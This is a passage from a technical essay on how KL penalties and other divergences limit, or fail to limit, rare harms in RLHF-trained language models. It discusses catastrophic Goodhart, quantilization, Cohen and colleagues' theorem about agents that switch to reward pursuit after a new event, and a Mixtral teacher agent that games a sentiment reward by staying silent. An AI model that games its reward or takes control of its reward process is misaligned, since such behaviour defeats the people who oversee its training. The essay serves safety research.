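When rewards differ, the forward penalty favors the better response much less strongly. For the two equally likely poems with rewards 0.1 apart and $\beta = 0.01$, the better poem becomes about 20 times as likely as the other, compared with 22,000 times under the reverse penalty. But the forward penalty also suppresses bad responses less. In the running example, three responses have reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. With $\beta = 0.1$, the forward penalty leaves the worst response with a probability of about 3%, while the reverse penalty reduces it to roughly 1 in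 80 million. If the worst response is dangerous, 3% may be far too much.

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) directly compares the forward and reverse penalties on mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The reverse penalty worked better, probably because the forward penalty kept the model's outputs more random than is useful for mathematical reasoning. The same randomness might be welcome in creative writing.

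The direction of the penalty is separate from the direction in which training fits its target. Lambert points out that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, minimizes the forward divergence between the target distribution and the model, while KL-penalized reinforcement learning minimizes the reverse divergence. Lambert describes reinforcement learning as better at preserving old abilities, even though the forward divergence penalizes a model for missing any part of the target. To cover all the new examples, supervised fine-tuning may have to move probability away from what the model did before, whereas reinforcement learning can adjust answers the model already gives and leave the rest alone.

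## Does a small relative entropy keep rare harms rare?

The worst things a language model could write are often things it almost never writes. Suppose a reference model gives working instructions for making a poison once in a million responses. Training it within a small KL budget limits how common such responses can become, but that limit can be far higher than one in a million.

### What a budget allows for a single event

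Sort all responses into two classes, those that contain the instructions and those that don't. Let $p$ be the probability of the first class under the reference model and $p'$ its probability under the new one. By the chain rule, the relative entropy is at least the part between the two classes:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \;\ge\; p'\log\frac{p'}{p} + (1-p')\log\frac{1-p'}{1-p}.$$

With a budget of $\Delta$ nats, $p'$ can take any value for which the right-hand side is at most $\Delta$. No tighter limit holds in general, because a model that changes only the odds between the two classes uses exactly this amount. The highest possible values of $p'$ are:

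| Original probability | 0.01 nats | 0.1 nats | 1 nat | 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.82% | 3.7% | 22% | no limit |
| 1 in a million | 0.16% | 1.2% | 9.5% | 76% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.08% | 0.68% | 5.9% | 52% |

The 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for cheerful language would let a one-in-a-million harm occur in about three quarters of all responses. A limit of 13.8 nats, the natural log of a million, would let it occur in every response. Starting out rarer helps surprisingly little, because raising an event's probability from $p$ to $p'$ takes roughly $p'\log(p'/p)$ nats, and the original probability appears only inside the logarithm. To guarantee that a one-in-a-million event becomes at most ten times as likely, developers would need a limit of about 0.000014 nats.

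A budget on the average over prompts is looser still. With an average of 0.1 nats, training could leave 99% of prompts alone and use 10 nats on each of the rest, where the limit on the probability of harm would be 76% instead of 1.2%. Direct requirements on average harm have a similar weakness. In *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, Latham and Moharrami (2026) study KL-penalized training in which the average of a second reward, such as a safety score, must stay above a set level. The optimum is an exponential tilt by a weighted sum of the two rewards. They prove limits on how far a trained model can violate the requirement, but note that these limits apply to the average over prompts and guarantee nothing about a particular prompt or response.

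The figures in the table are worst cases. The exponential tilt makes responses with below-average rewards rarer, so only harmful responses that the reward model mistakenly scores highly can become more common. But protecting against the reward model's mistakes is one of the main reasons to use a KL penalty.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, write that a KL limit ensures that very bad outcomes stay very unlikely if they are unlikely under the reference policy. By the calculation above, this holds only when the KL budget is very small. They are right that impossible outcomes stay impossible, but hardly any text is impossible for a language model, because models normally compute token probabilities with softmax, which gives every token a positive probability.

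Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) give an extreme case in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They searched for token strings that a reward model would score highly, and the highest-scoring one they found had a probability of about $10^{-582}$ under their reference chat model. A model could output this string 1% of the time, and otherwise behave like the reference model, with a relative entropy of only 13.35 nats.

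### When a little probability buys unlimited reward

That string was not worth pursuing, because it would raise the average reward by only about 0.02. If some responses had enormous rewards, they could dominate the average even at a tiny probability.

Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true utility of a response and $X$ is the error. They consider a proxy reward with a heavy tail under the reference model, meaning that the probability of a reward above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$ for $a > 0$. Incomes and financial returns are standard examples of heavy-tailed quantities.

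Their construction picks a high threshold $t$ and scales up the probabilities of all responses with rewards above it, by the same factor, until they total $c/t$. It scales down all other responses to compensate. The shifted probability is about $c/t$ and lands on rewards above $t$, so the average rises by at least about $c$. If $\bar F(t)$ is the original probability of a reward above $t$, the relative entropy is at most about

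$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{\bar F(t)}.$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the relative entropy goes to zero as the threshold rises, while the gain stays at $c$ or more. Since $c$ can be any number, the average reward can be arbitrarily high at an arbitrarily small relative entropy.

For example, suppose the probability of a reward above $t$ is $t^{-3}$ for $t \ge 1$, which gives an average of 1.5. Raising the average by 10 takes 0.68 nats of relative entropy if probability is shifted to responses with rewards above 100, 0.098 nats if the threshold is 1,000, and 0.0002 nats if it is a million. With an exponential tail, $\bar F(t) = e^{-t}$, $\log(1/\bar F(t))$ grows as fast as $t$, so the relative entropy needed to raise the average by $c$ in this way levels off near $c$ nats. It falls toward zero only when the tail is heavier than exponential.

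If true utility $V$ is light-tailed, its average can barely rise when the relative entropy is close to zero, so the proxy reward can grow without limit while the model becomes no more useful. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their result limits only improvements in utility. If the damage from a model's worst responses is heavy-tailed and the reward model scores those responses highly, the same construction can make the expected damage arbitrarily large.

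With a KL penalty instead of a budget, a heavy-tailed reward has no optimum. The normalizing constant $Z$ is infinite for every $\beta$, so the exponential tilt doesn't exist, and the result depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the relative entropy would probably both grow, which leaves some room for real improvement. They are more pessimistic about a fixed budget. A model that has used up its budget can get more reward only by exploiting errors more severely, and to stay within the budget it must do so less often or let the quality of its other answers fall. They expect quality to fall, because at high rewards that sacrifices less reward.

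Bounded rewards would prevent the average from growing without limit, but they can cause other errors. For example, a stock-trading agent with a bounded reward would have no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming a huge one.

### Light tails are not enough

Kwa and colleagues prove a more hopeful theorem for light-tailed errors. If the error $X$ and the utility $V$ are independent and light-tailed, and $V$ has no upper limit, then average utility under the KL-optimal model grows without limit as $\beta$ goes to zero.

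This is easy to see when the tilt exists. The tilt multiplies probabilities by $e^{(X+V)/\beta} = e^{X/\beta}e^{V/\beta}$. If the error $X$ and the utility $V$ are independent, each factor changes only its own variable's distribution, so utility rises exactly as it would if the reward contained no error. The error adds relative entropy without raising utility. If both are normally distributed and the error has three times the variance of the utility, three quarters of the relative entropy comes from raising the error.

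It matters a great deal here whether the error is independent of utility. In one of their counterexamples, utility has a standard normal distribution, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when utility is between −1 and 1 but is zero otherwise. Both utility and error are light-tailed, and the proxy is right on average at every level of utility. Yet the highest scores go to responses with middling utility and large errors. Kwa and colleagues state that average utility goes to 0 as one selects for ever higher scores. I calculate a limit of 1, but in either case average utility stops improving.

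They also show that heavy tails are a problem for selection without any KL term. Suppose the error $X$ and the utility $V$ are independent, $X$ satisfies a condition slightly stronger than heavy-tailedness, and $V$ has a much lighter tail. As the score threshold rises, the average utility of responses above it approaches the average before selection, because an extreme score is most likely due to a huge error.

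Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy tails by scoring 30,000 strings of random tokens and 16,000 passages of text from a chat model, using reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores on random strings were roughly normal, and so were the larger model's scores on the chat model's text. The larger model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. This is decent evidence against heavy tails in ordinary output, but samples of this size contain few or no one-in-a-million responses. Their search for high-scoring strings partly makes up for this, though it covered only a tiny fraction of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible strings. They conclude that the KL penalty cannot by itself explain why RLHF has worked with imperfect rewards.

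*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats best-of-n as a competition between the highest-scoring correct and incorrect answers. It finds that even normally distributed rewards can lead to reward hacking if the scores of incorrect answers vary widely.

For example, suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and scores are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for correct answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for incorrect ones. Among answers that score above 1, 62% are correct, but among those above 4, only about 6% are. The exponential tilt has the same weakness. As $\beta$ falls, the share of correct answers rises to 54% at $\beta = 3$, then declines, and below $\beta = 1.5$ it is lower than the original 50%.

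Two related approaches adjust how they select responses according to the tail of the reward distribution. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) argues that the shape of the tail under the reference model largely determines whether rare, extreme scores take over. Its rewards have a maximum of 1, and it uses "heavy tail" to mean that many responses score close to that maximum, which differs from Kwa's situation. *Whether or Where?* (2026) measures how true utility varies with a response's rank by score, which requires labeled outcomes as well as scores. This is a serious limitation for rare harms, because the labeled sample would need to include some.

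### Capping every response

The most direct remedy is a likelihood-ratio cap, which limits how many times more probable any response can become:

$$\pi(y) \le K\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\quad\text{for every } y.$$

Adding this up over all the responses in an event gives $p' \le Kp$. A cap of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, keeps the probability of a one-in-a-million harm to at most about 2.2%, while a relative entropy budget of 10 nats allows up to about 76%. The cap is stricter because any model within it also has a relative entropy of at most $\log K$. It also covers harms of unequal severity. If each response has a severity of zero or more, the expected severity rises by at most a factor of $K$, even if nobody knows the individual severities.

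The policy that gets the most reward under the cap multiplies the probability of the highest-scoring response by $K$, then does the same down the ranking until the probabilities add up to 1. This is the same as sampling from the top $1/K$ of the reference model's responses. Jessica Taylor proposed this method, called quantilization, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a 0.1-quantilizer, which samples from the top 10%, has at most 10 times the expected harm of its base distribution, and no other strategy with the same guarantee does better.

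In the running example, a cap of $K = 2.12$ gives new probabilities of about 0.15, 0.64 and 0.21 and an average reward of 1.06. The exponential tilt with the same average reward makes the rarest response 3.4 times as likely, compared with 2.12 times under the cap. The cap therefore makes the smaller change as measured by the largest probability ratio, but the larger change as measured by relative entropy, at 0.43 nats compared with 0.30.

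Best-of-$n$ sampling returns one of $n$ draws from the reference model, so it can make an event at most $n$ times as likely. Under best-of-16, a one-in-a-million harm can rise to at most 16 in a million. A KL budget equal to best-of-16's divergence, about 1.8 nats, would allow that harm in roughly one response in six. Similarly, if an editor accepts a share $A$ of the reference model's output, no response becomes more than $1/A$ times as likely. The earlier defense of the tilt as a kind of filter is therefore convincing when the filter accepts a substantial share of responses, but much less so when it rejects nearly everything.

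The most obvious drawback of caps is that they also limit rare successes. If a model finds a correct proof once in a million attempts, a cap of $e^{10}$ keeps the probability of that proof to at most about 2.2%. Caps also restrict harmless changes of style. In the earlier example, always writing "large" in the 20 places makes some responses $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as likely.

MIRI notes that the method depends strongly on the base distribution and behaves poorly in repeated games. If each of ten successive choices can become up to 10 times as likely as under the base distribution, the whole sequence can become up to ten billion times as likely. Even for a single choice, the method only limits the risk to a multiple of the original risk. To be 95% confident by sampling alone that a harm is rarer than one in a million, developers would need about three million responses without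 a single case.

The guarantee also assumes that the reward omits only harms. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that the guarantee fails if the reward may also omit benefits of unlimited size. Suppose 5% of an assistant's actions are safety checks, each of which does 100 units of good that the reward ignores, and every other action does one unit of damage. The assistant does good on average, but if the checks lower its score, a quantilizer will drop them and keep the damaging actions. If the omitted benefits and harms are both unlimited, only exact imitation of the base distribution has a guarantee.

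Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks by training them to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations. In one task, the proxy reward for a hopping robot was how far it leaned forward, and an agent that maximized this reward fell over. Quantilizers beat the maximizing agents on all three tasks. A quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

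### Chi-squared regularization

Between a KL budget and a cap there is the chi-squared divergence,

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac12\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-1\right)^2.$$

Half the chi-squared divergence penalizes the ratio of new to old probability, whereas relative entropy penalizes the logarithm of that ratio, so it penalizes large increases much more heavily. If this divergence is at most $D$, an event with original probability $p$ can rise to a probability of at most $p + \sqrt{2D\,p(1-p)}$. For a one-in-a-million event, this maximum is 0.045% at $D = 0.1$ and 0.45% at $D = 10$.

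Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, recommend it because it controls the effect of errors in the reward model. Let $e(y)$ be the error on response $y$. A reward model fitted to the reference model's responses may have a small average squared error on them, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality carries this over to the new model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e| \;\le\; \sqrt{1+2D_{\chi^2}}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^2]}.$$

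The same inequality rules out catastrophic Goodhart for any reward with finite variance. In the earlier example with a tail of $t^{-3}$, a change could raise the average reward by 10 with an arbitrarily small KL divergence, but its chi-squared divergence would be at least 67, however far into the tail it moved probability.

Under a pure chi-squared penalty, the optimal model multiplies each probability by a factor that rises in a straight line with the reward, and sets it to zero where that line falls below zero. Huang and colleagues add a KL term so that no response disappears entirely. The optimal ratio $z = \pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ then satisfies

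$$z + \log z = \frac{r(y) - c}{\beta},$$

where the constant $c$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, no ratio can exceed $1 + R/\beta$. To see why, note that the ratios average 1 under the reference model, so some response has a ratio of at most 1, and its left-hand side is at most 1. No other response's left-hand side can be more than $R/\beta$ higher. For the KL penalty alone, the same argument gives a limit of $e^{R/\beta}$. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the limits are 11 and about 22,000.

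One of their examples applies this to an unreliable reward. A model gives a safe answer half the time and each of two unusual answers once in 2,000 times. The true reward is 0.5 for the safe answer, 1 for one of the unusual answers, and 0 for everything else. The training comparisons happen to include neither unusual answer, so the reward model may give the 1 to the wrong one. If it does, the exponential tilt with $\beta$ at about 0.072 gives the wrong answer and the safe answer a probability of almost 50% each. With the mixed penalty and the same $\beta$, I get 0.4% for the wrong answer and 98.9% for the safe one.

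That comparison is somewhat unfair to KL, because a given $\beta$ is a weaker restraint under KL. With the best $\beta$, about 0.145, the tilt gives the safe answer 94% of the time. But developers can't know this value in advance, and the mixed penalty is much less sensitive to the choice of $\beta$.

Huang and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a 1-billion-parameter model to write summaries. They compared their method with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on people's comparisons without a separate reward model and has the KL penalty built in. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. With $\beta = 0.05$ and one pass through the data, their method won 56.5% of the time and DPO won 55.8%. With $\beta = 0.005$, the win rates were 50.6% and 14.7%. These win rates measure the general quality of summaries, not rare harms, but they do show that their method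 tolerated a badly chosen $\beta$ better than DPO did.

The chi-squared divergence protects better against rare harms, but it is also the member of Caticha and Giffin's family with $\eta = 1$, so it can introduce unrequested links between traits, like the earlier one between tone and length. Huang and colleagues also say it is unclear how to find the best $\beta$ from data.

### Other divergences

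Chi-squared, KL and likelihood-ratio caps all belong to another family, the Rényi divergences, which have a parameter $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ approaches 1 they become relative entropy, at $\alpha = 2$ a budget is equivalent to one on chi-squared, and as $\alpha$ grows without limit they become the log of the largest likelihood ratio. For $\alpha > 1$, a budget of $D$ implies

$$p' \le (p\,e^{D})^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}.$$

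The limit on a rare event's new probability $p'$ therefore tightens steadily as $\alpha$ increases. It scales with the square root of $p$ at $\alpha = 2$ and becomes nearly proportional to $p$ when $\alpha$ is large. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that for any $\alpha$ above 1, a fixed budget rules out unlimited reward for a wide class of tails, including many heavier than exponential.

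For the broader class of f-divergences, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, give a general formula for the optimal model:

$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,(f')^{-1}\!\left(\frac{r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. It requires the reference model to give every response some probability, and a function $f$ that keeps the optimum from setting any probability to zero. Pure chi-squared fails this condition.

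The derivative $f'(t)$ measures how fast the penalty grows as a response that is already $t$ times as likely as before becomes more likely. This rate rises in proportion to $t$ for chi-squared and as $\log t$ for relative entropy. It has a fixed upper limit for forward relative entropy and for the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of KL), so these two penalties do little to keep a rare, high-scoring response rare. A limit of 0.1 nats on forward relative entropy lets the probability of a one-in-a-million event rise to 9.5%. Wu and colleagues prove that their training algorithms learn efficiently for the whole class of penalties covered by the formula, but they measure success by the penalized objective, so they don't show which penalty is safest.

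Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any event. It treats a rise from zero to 1% the same as a rise from 50% to 51%. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on total variation, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the expected reward, even if the reference model is perfectly trustworthy. Every unit of probability moved counts equally toward the limit, so all of it goes where the reward is highest. In the running example, this produces the rival change that left the middle response alone. That change looked conservative, but Cohen and colleagues worry about cases in which the actions with the highest reward are the dangerous ones.

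The table below gives the highest frequency a one-in-a-million event could reach with each measure limited to 0.1. For the cap, the limit applies to the log of the ratio. The units differ, so the figures mainly indicate how well each measure protects rare events.

| Measure | Highest frequency, per million | What it protects | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy, reverse direction | 12,000 | The absence of responses that were impossible before | Rare harms with high reward |
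| Relative entropy, forward direction | 95,000 | The presence of responses that were possible before | Rare harms, even more so |
| Chi-squared | 450 | The average accuracy of the reward model | The independence of separate traits |
| Likelihood-ratio cap | 1.1 | Every event, in proportion to its original probability | Rare good responses, which stay rare |
| Total variation | 100,000 | The frequency of common behavior | Everything that has the highest reward |

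## What if the reference is only an approximation of behavior we trust?

Every measure in that table compares the new model with the reference model, so it protects people only as far as the reference model behaves well. Often the reference is itself an approximation of the behavior developers trust. They may trust the way careful people would answer a question, but nobody can write down the probability of each answer those people might give, so developers train a network to imitate such answers and use it as the reference. This gives three distributions: the trusted behavior $\tau$, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ that imitates it, and the new model $\pi$, which the KL penalty keeps close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

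The new model can be very close to the reference, and the reference a very good imitation, while the new model is infinitely far from the trusted behavior. Cohen and colleagues prove this in two lines. Take any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, and suppose that trusted people never do a certain harmful thing, while the reference and the new model both do it with probability $\varepsilon/2$. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = 0,\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\tau\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\log(1-\varepsilon/2) \le \varepsilon,\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau) = \infty.$$

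Imitation training makes the middle quantity small. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023), for example, proves that $\mathrm{KL}(\tau\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. But this forward divergence hardly penalizes an imitator for behavior its demonstrators never show. If an imitator gives such behavior a one-in-a-million chance, that adds only a millionth of a nat to the divergence. By the calculation in the previous section, a policy with a budget of 1 nat could then show that behavior 9.5% of the time.

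A simple identity shows what is missing:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\tau(y)}\right].$$

The last term is large when the new model often gives responses whose probability the reference overestimates. The KL penalty leaves this term out, and imitation training doesn't control it either, because its loss is an average over the demonstrators' responses, not the new model's. If some of the overestimated responses have high rewards, reinforcement learning will tend to make them more common.

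### An ideal imitator in a new situation

A better imitator and more data do not necessarily solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues prove that it remains even for Solomonoff induction, an idealized imitator that considers every program that could be producing the demonstrators' actions. It gives a program of $\ell$ bits an initial weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so simpler programs start with more weight, and updates the weights by Bayes's rule after each action. Its prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

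Suppose trusted people choose the first actions, and later some event happens for the first time. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, the event is that the next action will probably send an email to the White House. For each program $\nu$ that the imitator considers, there is a longer program $\nu'$ that behaves exactly like $\nu$ until the event, and from then on searches for high-reward actions and takes them. The extra code has to specify the reward, the event and a number that determines when the search stops. If this code takes $\Delta$ bits, the initial weight of $\nu'$ is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times that of $\nu$.

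Until the event, $\nu$ and $\nu'$ make identical predictions, so no amount of data can change the ratio of their weights. When the event occurs, programs that are about to pursue reward therefore have at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy they all switch to. For every sequence of actions $y$ after the event,

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \ge 2^{-\Delta}\,\pi^*(y), \quad\text{so}\quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \Delta\log 2.$$

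If the extra code takes 100 bits, a policy that gets nearly the highest possible reward is within 69 nats of the reference, even if the trusted people would never act that way. (This figure multiplies the bits by $\log 2$, following the proof. The theorem as stated divides by $\log 2$, which gives a weaker bound.)

The bound barely depends on how long the policy then runs. A policy that differed from its reference by 0.1 nats on each of a million actions would use 100,000 nats in total, but $\pi^*$ uses at most 69. An agent can also copy the reference until the event without using any nats, and save its whole budget for the switch.

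A likelihood-ratio cap helps only if it is tight. The inequality above holds for every sequence, so a cap of $2^{\Delta}$ permits the full switch. Suppose the switch has probability $2^{-100}$ under the reference. A cap of $e^{10}$ then keeps its probability below $2\times10^{-26}$, while a KL budget of 10 nats lets the agent switch about 15% of the time.

More training data makes little difference. It improves the imitator in familiar situations, but the bound contains no term for the amount of data. More data affects the bound only because simple events gradually stop being new, so the next unprecedented event takes more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues show that this description length grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the logarithm of the time. Their proof uses the fact that reaching a particular time step is always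 unprecedented, and some very large numbers, such as $10^{1000}$, have very short descriptions. They give self-driving cars as a practical parallel, because the cars keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

### What the theorem assumes

No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly, and a neural network trained on text may not share its preference for short programs. Cohen and colleagues cite OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's argument that neural networks generalize well because they approximate this preference. That argument makes the theorem suggestive for language models, but it does not provide a value of $\Delta$ for a real one. The number that determines when the search stops is also hard to interpret and could be long.

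The theorem guarantees that a high-reward policy exists within the budget, but a training algorithm still has to find it. The policy is harmful only if getting nearly the highest reward is harmful, so the result would be welcome for a reward that people would be happy to see maximized. Cohen and colleagues, however, have in mind a very capable agent that could get the most reward by taking control of the process that assigns it.

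An imitator without an optimizer is much less worrying. In the 100-bit example, the imitator alone has a probability of about $10^{-30}$ of starting to pursue reward. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue against several claims that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans would pose an extinction risk. The theorem applies when someone uses reinforcement learning to look for the imitator's least likely behavior and make it common.

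### A teacher that stops talking

Cohen and colleagues tested whether anything similar happens with a real model by having Mixtral, an open-weight language model, play both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student. They trained an agent to write the teacher's lines. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 from an automatic sentiment classifier, with higher rewards for more positive replies. The original Mixtral wrote the student's lines and was also the reference for the teacher. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

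Their first attempts used an ordinary KL penalty. It was either too weak to matter once the agent had found a rewarding strategy, or so strong that the agent never learned anything. They therefore built a KL budget for the whole conversation into the agent's network, with a limit of 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier scored each empty reply as neutral, at 0.5. That is a low score for one reply, but many empty replies fit into 256 tokens. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. A budget of 10 nats was too small to change the spacing or ensure empty replies, but the teacher used nearly all of it trying to establish the same pattern.

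GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Reference against 10-nat agent | Reference, 84.7% | Reference, 71.0% |
| Reference against 20-nat agent | Reference, 88.7% | Reference, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

The judge was a weak model by current standards, but even a weak model can detect that a teacher has stopped answering.

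Cohen and colleagues argue that the agent moved further from real conversations than from the reference. An agent that always follows a pattern can stay within 10 nats of the reference only if the reference produces that pattern at least once in about 22,000 conversations ($e^{10}$). They doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly say nothing to a student who had just said, "I didn't want to bother you." This argument is plausible but rough, because the 10-nat agent did not always keep the conversation silent, and an agent that succeeded only half the time could stay within 10 nats of data in which silence occurred once in two billion conversations. Mixtral also learned from a lot of text unrelated to teaching, and blank forms and broken transcripts may well be common in it. If so, Mixtral could be imitating its training data accurately, and the mistake would be to treat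 that data as trusted behavior.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. The theorem's policy is simple because it maximizes reward. Silence is also simple, but, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, not for that reason. The experiment also included no unprecedented event. And a budget of 20 nats is large enough to cause trouble even with a perfect reference, since it permits any behavior that occurs once in 485 million conversations. The experiment does show how little relative entropy an agent needs to push a language model into a simple pattern that the model would rarely start by itself. A reader of Cohen and colleagues on the forum LessWrong compared this to adversarial examples, in which someone alters an image within a small permitted distance until a classifier mislabels it.

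### Total KL and KL per token

Cohen and colleagues also retrained the agents on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budgets. The 10-nat agent's replies were empty about as often as before, and the 20-nat agent's were empty more often, even though the longer conversations halved the average KL per token.

The agent uses most of its KL budget on the first few replies. The reference predicts each token from the conversation so far, so after several silent turns it predicts more silence. From then on, the agent can stay silent while following the reference almost exactly, which adds almost no KL. A longer conversation mostly adds more of these low-KL tokens, which lowers the average KL per token without making the behavior any more normal.

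Both 20 nats over 512 tokens and 10 nats over 256 tokens average about 0.04 nats per token. A developer who looked only at this average would treat the two agents as equally conservative, although the 20-nat agent is silent more often. At that rate, a 10,000-token conversation has a total budget of 400 nats, enough for many such switches. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think in terms of total KL.

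### An imitator that asks for help

They propose replacing the reference with one that never overestimates an action's probability. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) had already designed such an imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Like Solomonoff induction, it keeps a weighted list of possible models of the demonstrator. It ranks them by weight and keeps each model whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. For each action, it then uses the lowest probability that any of these models assigns.

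Suppose two models of the demonstrator remain. One assigns probability 0.7 to option A and 0.3 to option B, and the other assigns 0.5 to each. The imitator chooses A with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.3. With the remaining probability of 0.2, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the true model's initial weight, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true model always stays on the list. As long as it does, the imitator's probability for any action is at most the demonstrator's. The last term of the identity above is then zero or negative, which gives

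$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau) \le \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

So any policy within a budget of the imitator is within the same budget of the trusted behavior. Adding a model to the list can only lower the imitator's probabilities, so programs that start to pursue reward after a new event no longer matter. If such programs are on the list when the event occurs, they disagree with the true model, and the imitator asks for help. Cohen and colleagues describe this as a change from "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

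The requests become rarer. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if you cube the probability of asking at each step, the sum of the cubes is finite. That bound allows, for example, a probability of $1/\sqrt{t}$ at step $t$, or about 2,000 requests in the first million steps. In a toy example, the imitator learns to recommend restaurants for a travel agency whose clients leave if the recommendations don't match their tastes. It asked for help about 487 times in some 12,300 recommendations, and no client left in any of 20 runs. At one point the models on its list gave one combination of restaurant features probabilities from 11% to 44%, and the imitator used 11%.

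The proven bound is far weaker than this performance. With equal initial weights, the formula for the toy example limits the sum of cubes to about $2\times10^{50}$, which is too large to constrain a run of 32,768 steps. The guarantee also requires the true demonstrator to be among the models considered. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a forum post about the method, points out that the imitator can be bigger than the demonstrator it models, but it is still a strong assumption that one of the programs considered exactly describes a person. And developers have to set $\alpha$ without knowing the true model's initial weight.

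The most serious difficulty is that nobody knows how to compute a good approximation for language models. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might be a start, but they hesitate to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities. A reader on LessWrong objected that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. For example, people might reward a win at chess without being able to think of the winning moves. Cohen and colleagues largely accept this limit and aim for performance that is somewhat superhuman and not catastrophic.

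### Practical relatives of the remedy

Consensus sampling is probably the closest thing to a practical version. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume that at least $s$ out of $k$ models are safe, without knowing which. Their algorithm picks a model at random and draws a response from it. It then computes the probability of that response under each model, and accepts the response with probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all $k$. After $R$ rejections it gives no answer. A response that is likely under only one model has little chance of being accepted.

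The probability of any response is then at most $R$ times its average probability under the safe models. Kalai and colleagues don't propose the sampler as a reference for training. But if we used it as one, the identity above implies that a policy that always answers and is within $b$ nats of the sampler would be within $b + \log R$ nats of the safe models' average. With $R = 4$, $\log R$ is only about 1.4 nats.

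In a test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources hid a credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time. With $R=4$, consensus sampling answered every prompt and never returned a picture with the hidden number. The test was easy because only the source that hid the number gave its pictures a probability of 1.

Long text is much harder for the algorithm, which answers only if the safe models often give similar probabilities to the same response. This overlap can shrink exponentially with the response's length. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) adds a requirement that the system always keep some chance of eventually giving a usable answer, though that answer may be risky. Models trained on similar text may also share faults. If all of them predict more silence after a few silent turns, consensus sampling will not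 prevent it.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) studies when a learner with a supervisor can be guaranteed to avoid irreparable mistakes. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) adds a guarantee of high reward and notes that most earlier work with a mentor addressed only safety. Neither paper provides a trusted reference for a language model.

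### References that are too certain

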